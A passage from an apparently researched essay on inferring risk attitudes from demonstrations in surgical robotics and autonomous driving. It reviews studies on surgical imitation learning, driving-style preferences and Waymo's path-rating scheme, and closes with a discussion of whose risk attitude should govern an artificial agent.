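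- Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, trained a robot arm to grip and pull the loose thread while a surgeon sews.
- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, trained a robot to pick up needles and to make the cut in gallbladder surgery.
- Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a two-armed robot to remove the appendix of a live rabbit.

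| Paper | Source of demonstrations | Selection | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moghani and colleagues | A human operator with virtual-reality controllers, in simulation | 50 per task | Completing the task |
| Wang and colleagues | One operator, on a silicone pad | All 160 kept | Gripping the thread |
| Chen and colleagues (gallbladder task) | 700 on a model gallbladder, 700 from surgical video | Clips of the task, with extreme movements capped | Cutting the target without hurting other tissue |
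| Yee and colleagues | A surgeon operating on live rabbits | 849 of 1,003 kept | Completing the operation |

None of the four papers describes checking the demonstrations against a surgical safety norm. Yee and colleagues did the most filtering, dropping 135 recordings because the sensor data were poor or the recording was not part of the procedure, and 19 because a label was missing or the data ended early. Their safety measures apply while the robot operates. For example, it can use the electric cutting tool only if five conditions hold, including a closed jaw and an operator's permission. The robot completed the operation in three of four rabbits, and all four survived the following week.

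The omission hardly matters for some of these tasks, such as lifting a needle off a pad, which has no equivalent of CVS. But the success measures still leave out things a surgeon would care about. Wang and colleagues explain that an assistant should keep gentle tension on the thread, but a robot passes their main test if it grips the thread, no matter how hard it then pulls.

Wang and colleagues used a single operator to keep the style of movement consistent. This makes imitation easier, but it also prevents anyone from noticing that operator's bad habits by comparing them with another operator's.

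Practice materials also make it harder to learn caution from these records. Damaging a silicone pad harms nobody, so a careful demonstrator has little reason to work more slowly than a careless one. The rabbit recordings have a milder version of this problem. The surgeon rehearsed the cut many times on each animal with the current off and turned it on only for the final recording, so at most four of the 849 demonstrations include a real cut.

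Imitating the surgeon more closely may not make the robot safer either. When Yee and colleagues compared designs in a simulator, letting more of the robot's vision network adapt to the demonstrations reduced the error in predicting the surgeon's movements from 0.152 to 0.142. But the share of runs in which the robot strained dangerously against the entry point in the body rose from 6% to 69%.

The gallbladder task in *SurgVIL* comes closest to the decision CVS governs. The robot starts after someone has clipped the duct or artery, so a person has already decided what to cut. Adding surgical video to the training data raised the average success rate by 41.7 percentage points on normal animal tissue and 23.3 on abnormal tissue. Robots trained only on the model gallbladder sometimes approached the wrong tube, which is the mistake CVS is designed to prevent.

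Chen and colleagues' abnormal group included cases where the duct and artery were "not fully dissected". This is a reasonable test of whether the robot can find its target in unfamiliar conditions. In a patient, however, incomplete dissection may mean that the surgeon has not achieved the critical view of safety (CVS) and should not cut yet. The benchmark counts a clean cut as a success and gives no credit for stopping.

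Researchers could select only clips from operations that achieved CVS, but they would need many operations to find enough. If each clip came from a different operation, collecting 700 would require about 3,900 operations at the Sichuan rate for gallbladders without much inflammation, and 14,000 at the 5% rate in the larger database. This filter would also discard operations in which the surgeon recognised that CVS was out of reach and switched to a bail-out, which also follows the norm. A robot would need those operations to learn when not to cut.

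## What ratings, questions and stated norms add

Because records of driving and surgery rarely show why somebody took a risk, a learning system needs other evidence. It can ask people whether they like a stretch of driving they have experienced, have trained raters score the driving, or check it against a written rule. Any of these can conflict with the demonstrations. For example, many people reject their own driving when they experience it as passengers.

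### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, put this question to 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile route with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slow car. In a later session, they rode as passengers and experienced four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was theirs, and disguised it by changing the scenery, reordering the tasks and smoothing the steering. For each of four test tasks, the students rated how much they would want each style for everyday use and how closely it resembled their own driving.

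The researchers gave each style a defensiveness score, based on measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns. On average, the students preferred a style that was significantly more defensive than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one task. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% chose the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was.

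Careless answers probably don't explain the result, because choosing at random would have shifted the average towards aggression. The aggressive car was about 1.2 units bolder than the average student, while the defensive car was only about 0.6 units more careful. But the evidence is weaker than the p-value indicates, because the test treated about 60 ratings from 15 people as if they were independent. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On another, the students' choices were bolder than their own driving, partly because even the "defensive" car was less careful than the average student.

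If the finding is right, a method that perfectly recovered the reward function behind these students' driving would produce a car that many of them liked less than a more cautious one. One possible reason is that they drive less carefully than they mean to. Basu and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. And a passenger in a simulator isn't late for anything, so caution has no downside. The similarity ratings don't show which explanation is right, since people may like whatever matches their self-image, or may assume that whatever style they like is their own.

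### Later simulator studies

In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) recruited 42 people, ten of whom dropped out because of motion sickness. The other 32 steered along a winding rural road while software controlled the speed, then rode along it in four styles: passive, sportive, one that kept to the centre of the lane, and a replay of their own steering. Average satisfaction out of 10 was 8.3 for the passive style, 7.9 for the lane-centred one, 7.0 for the replay and 5.7 for the sportive one. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay.

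A preference for caution may not fully explain these ratings. The lane-centred car could corner harder than the passive one and did not move away from oncoming lorries, yet people rated it as significantly more reliable than the replay. A replay includes every wobble made by a driver new to the simulator, so participants may have been reacting to their own clumsy driving as much as to the risks they took.

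In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people adjusted an automated car's driving style on a screen. They chose slower, smoother driving than their own, with longer gaps, although some of the smoothness may come from how the software drives at any setting. The researchers describe the preferences as often "inversely related" to manual driving because a similarity measure was negative for most participants. But that measure can be negative for everyone if they all choose a car that drives somewhat more carefully than they do, even if the boldest drivers choose the boldest cars.

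By contrast, *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and Solernou, 2025) found that people rated an automated style as more comfortable and natural the more it resembled their own driving in speed, smoothness and lane position. Participants drove a route themselves and then rated three automated styles on 24 road sections. Haselberger and colleagues list four earlier studies in which people preferred their own style, two with the opposite result and two in which the preference depended on age.

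Some of this disagreement may come from asking different questions. Suppose somebody drives at 5 on a scale of caution and would like to be driven at 6. They will rate a car at 5 higher than a car at 2 or 9, so similarity to their own driving raises their ratings, as Peng and colleagues found. But they will prefer a car at 6 to one that copies their driving. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the assumption that people want a car that drives as they do, although its system also lets the user set the style directly.

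A car can also learn from corrections made while it is driving. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested this with 43 people and a cruise control that adjusts its speed at each point on a route. The software uses a simple model of the planner with two known human errors built in. It moves each pedal correction up to three seconds earlier because people react late, then averages the driver's speed with its own because people overreact. If the car was doing 70 km/h and the driver pushed it to 80, next time it will do about 75.

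With the adaptive version, drivers' satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.3 out of 5, and the share of time they spent overriding the system fell from 55% to 23%. Everyone tried the ordinary version first, so familiarity may have helped. The adaptive version also learned from accidental corrections, which drivers found irritating to undo. Schwager and colleagues propose that it should learn only from corrections a driver makes consistently, which would filter out slips but still let it learn corner-cutting. The ordinary version never exceeded the speed limit, while the adaptive one could if the driver had done so before.

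### How Waymo's raters score a path

Passengers mostly judge how a ride feels. Trained raters can also judge safety and legality, and they can score manoeuvres that nobody drove. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo with 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. The scoring works as follows:

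1. A rater finds the moment when the vehicle has to make an important decision.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12.
3. The rater picks three of these, including at least one that seems right for the situation.
4. Each path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Deductions add up, and the rater can take off more when a path has several faults.

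Xu and colleagues call 6 the minimum score for a safe and feasible path, and no scene's best path scored lower. They don't explain why they chose 6, and the deductions fit that threshold poorly. A path that is both unsafe and illegal can still score 6 if the rater makes no extra deduction. A path with a single safety fault scores 8, the same as one that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. The scheme therefore implies a risk preference, since one safety fault loses as many points as two faults of excessive caution. Taken literally, it also deducts the same 2 points for a near miss as for a collision.

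A driving system gets a rated path's score if its own path stays close enough to the rated one. At 40 km/h or more, this means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, with wider limits after five. Exceeding the limits by 20% at both times cuts a score of 10 to 6.3, and no scene can score below 4. This floor limits how much the worst outcomes lower the average. A system that scores 10 in nine scenes and causes a fatal crash in the tenth averages 9.4, which is higher than a system that scores 9 in every scene.

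Xu and colleagues don't report a score for the paths the recorded vehicles actually took. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) report a score of 8.13 for those paths in the 479 scenes with published ratings, almost the same as the 8.12 of a model they had trained. The recordings mix manual and autonomous driving, so 8.13 isn't purely a human score. It also doesn't mean that the vehicles usually made a serious mistake, because the best rated path in a scene may itself score less than 10, and a sensible recorded path loses points if it falls between the rated ones.

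Ratings can also serve as training data. *VL-DPO* (2026) retrained a model on the highest-rated path in each scene, and its average score rose from 7.08 to 7.86. Some of that gain may come from practice on unusual scenes. Still, unlike the NAVSIM filter, a rater can approve of crossing a line to avoid a falling scooter but penalise crossing it to skip a queue. Ratings reveal the risk attitudes of the raters and of whoever wrote their instructions, which may be quite unlike the demonstrator's.

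### Tests that separate the causes

To learn the demonstrator's own attitude to risk, we have to rule out the other causes of a risky act. The table gives a test for each cause, using versions of the late driver example. β is 0.5 except where the cause is random error or fatigue.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Repeat the same choice | The driver makes different choices on nearly half of paired trips (at β = 0.05), compared with about 4% for a consistent corner-cutter | Run with gambles; partly run with drivers |
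| False belief | Tell the driver the true danger | Speeding falls from 98% of late trips to under 1% | Run with an imagined yellow light; proposed for real driving and surgery |
| Fatigue | Compare early and late in a shift | When tired, the driver speeds more where it is a bad choice and less where it is a good one | Run for surgeons' technique; proposed for willingness to take risks |
| Corner-cutting | Make the driver bear the whole cost | Speeding falls from 98% to under 1% | Proposed |
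| Risk attitude | Ask whether the driver endorses the act | An informed driver who bears the cost endorses speeding and keeps doing it | Partly run, with passengers rating their own driving |

The repetition test is the easiest to run on the road. Schwager and colleagues describe earlier recordings in which drivers corrected the car on the same few curves of their commute each time but not on similar curves, so the corrections are unlikely to be slips.

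Kwon and colleagues' yellow-light survey comes closest to testing for false beliefs. Most people chose to stop whether or not the question gave the odds, but they were only imagining the drive. Telling real drivers the odds also lets them know that somebody is watching, so a comparison group should get a talk of the same length on an unrelated topic, such as tyre pressure. Drivers may also believe the figure but assume it applies to worse drivers than themselves.

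The corner-cutting test is hard to run accurately. Recording trips with the driver's family in the car may overstate the driver's caution, because many parents care more about their children's safety than their own. Making drivers pay for all the damage they cause would be more precise, but only for losses that money can cover.

Asking drivers whether they endorse their speeding has to come last, because those who hold a false belief or bear only a small share of the harm would also sincerely say yes. Their answer is evidence of risk attitude only after the other tests have ruled out those explanations. No study in the table applied more than one or two of the tests to the same risky habit. An active querying method could in principle schedule the tests, if it also repeated old situations.

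### When behaviour and statements disagree

The main argument for trusting behaviour is that people bear the consequences of what they do. A driver who keeps a long gap loses some time, whereas a passenger in a simulator can ask for one without losing anything. People may also describe themselves as they would like to be. Haselberger and colleagues warn that people's answers about their own driving may be biased towards what is socially desirable, and the Dutch surgeons' videos often contradicted their notes that a safety check had been done. Even honest answers can predict choices poorly. In Lazzati and Metelli's money game, a standard square-root curve fitted most people's choices better than the curve derived from their own answers.

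Behaviour, however, mixes what people want with what they misjudge and what they can't do. A statement can cover situations that have never come up, and it can include a reason. The passengers in these studies had just experienced the alternatives they rated, so their ratings deserve more weight than a person's general claim to be a careful driver.

Hindsight may be the most serious bias in ratings of risk. Waymo's raters can look ahead in the recording and see what other road users did next. Suppose that driving briskly past a child on the kerb ends in a collision once in 1,000 times, and that slowing down prevents it. If raters judge by what happened, driving briskly scores 10 in 999 scenes and, at worst, 0 in the other, an average of 9.99. Slowing down loses a point for unnecessary braking nearly every time and averages about 9, so a system trained on those scores would drive briskly past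 children. Raters could prevent this by penalising dangerous driving even when no collision follows, which the instructions allow, but they would then have to estimate the odds of a collision themselves.

Written rules avoid hindsight because they are set in advance, but they can still be wrong for a particular scene. Xu and colleagues point out that a vehicle might reasonably drive partly off the road to avoid an emergency, yet some benchmarks penalise this heavily. Constraint inference may instead discard a sound rule because demonstrators break it.

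Behaviour is probably most reliable as evidence of preferences when mistakes are frequent, minor and obvious to the person making them, as with how sharply to brake for a lower speed limit. People have had many chances to correct such habits. They have had almost no chance to correct how they handle rare disasters, so a written rule or an informed answer is usually better evidence of what they would want in those cases.

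Demonstrations and comparisons can also be combined. Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, use recorded human driving to decide which styles to try first, then ask the passenger to compare them. In simulation, this method found a suitable style faster and exposed the passenger to fewer bad ones.

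### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Even knowing a driver's risk attitude perfectly doesn't tell us how much risk a car should impose on other people. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whether a machine should act on behalf of its individual user or of those who control many machines, such as designers and regulators. The right choice can differ between the two even when everyone agrees on the odds and on how bad each outcome is.

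In one of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. Changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. The average number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing, but Thoma expects many people to stay in lane to rule out killing two, and considers this neither irrational nor immoral.

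A designer makes that choice for every car. Over 100,000 such moments, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200, with about a 0.7% chance that changing lanes kills more than 250. Thoma argues that, from the designer's position, the machine should be risk neutral, because being cautious each time almost certainly leads to more deaths overall.

Both answers have drawbacks. Acting for the user respects reasonable disagreement about risk, and could mean giving each car an adjustable risk setting, but it means accepting those extra deaths. Acting for designers and regulators gives governments and companies control over choices that individuals used to make. Users also have to live with the results of decisions they would have rejected. Thoma doesn't choose between them, but argues that a machine can't take both positions in the same decision.

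The argument from large numbers depends on how many times the gamble is repeated. Thoma also describes a rescue centre that can save one person for certain or take a chance on saving three. If that chance is 50%, gambling 100 times saves 150 people on average and almost never saves fewer than the 100 that the certain option would save. Thoma then considers a chance of 34%, where the gamble is still slightly better on average. In that case, 100 gambles would save fewer than 100 people about 46% of the time, and it would take about 27,000 gambles to bring the probability of doing worse than the certain option down to 1%. Few rescue centres will face that many, so a local service could reasonably remain cautious where a national regulator should not.

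The argument also assumes that the cases are independent and the odds are correct. Cars running the same software may share the same mistake. If changing lanes actually caused a fatal crash 0.2% of the time, the policy that looked better would kill 400 people instead of 200, and repeating the choice would offer no protection. So designers have reason to be cautious about their own estimates even if they are neutral about known risks.

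In the lane example, the three people in danger do not include the user or the designer. Suppose each of the three is equally likely to be the person at the roadside or either of the people in the other car. Each then has a 0.1% chance of dying if the car stays in lane and a 0.067% chance if it changes. However cautious they are, they all have reason to prefer the lower chance, because each faces only two outcomes, living or dying. The onlooker is the one who is reluctant to risk two deaths at once. Once the three know their positions, they will disagree, and Thoma deliberately sets aside the question of how to share risk fairly between people.

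This suggests dividing the decision by who bears the harm. Passengers can reasonably choose between a gentle ride and a brisk one, and the simulator studies are useful evidence of what they would choose, but not of what pedestrians would accept. The car should therefore count harm to pedestrians in full, even if its passengers care little about it.

In surgery, the patient's attitude to risk matters most. When the anatomy is unclear, switching to open surgery guarantees a larger wound but may lower the risk of a bile duct injury. Patients could reasonably differ about whether to switch, and recordings of surgeons don't show what a patient would choose.
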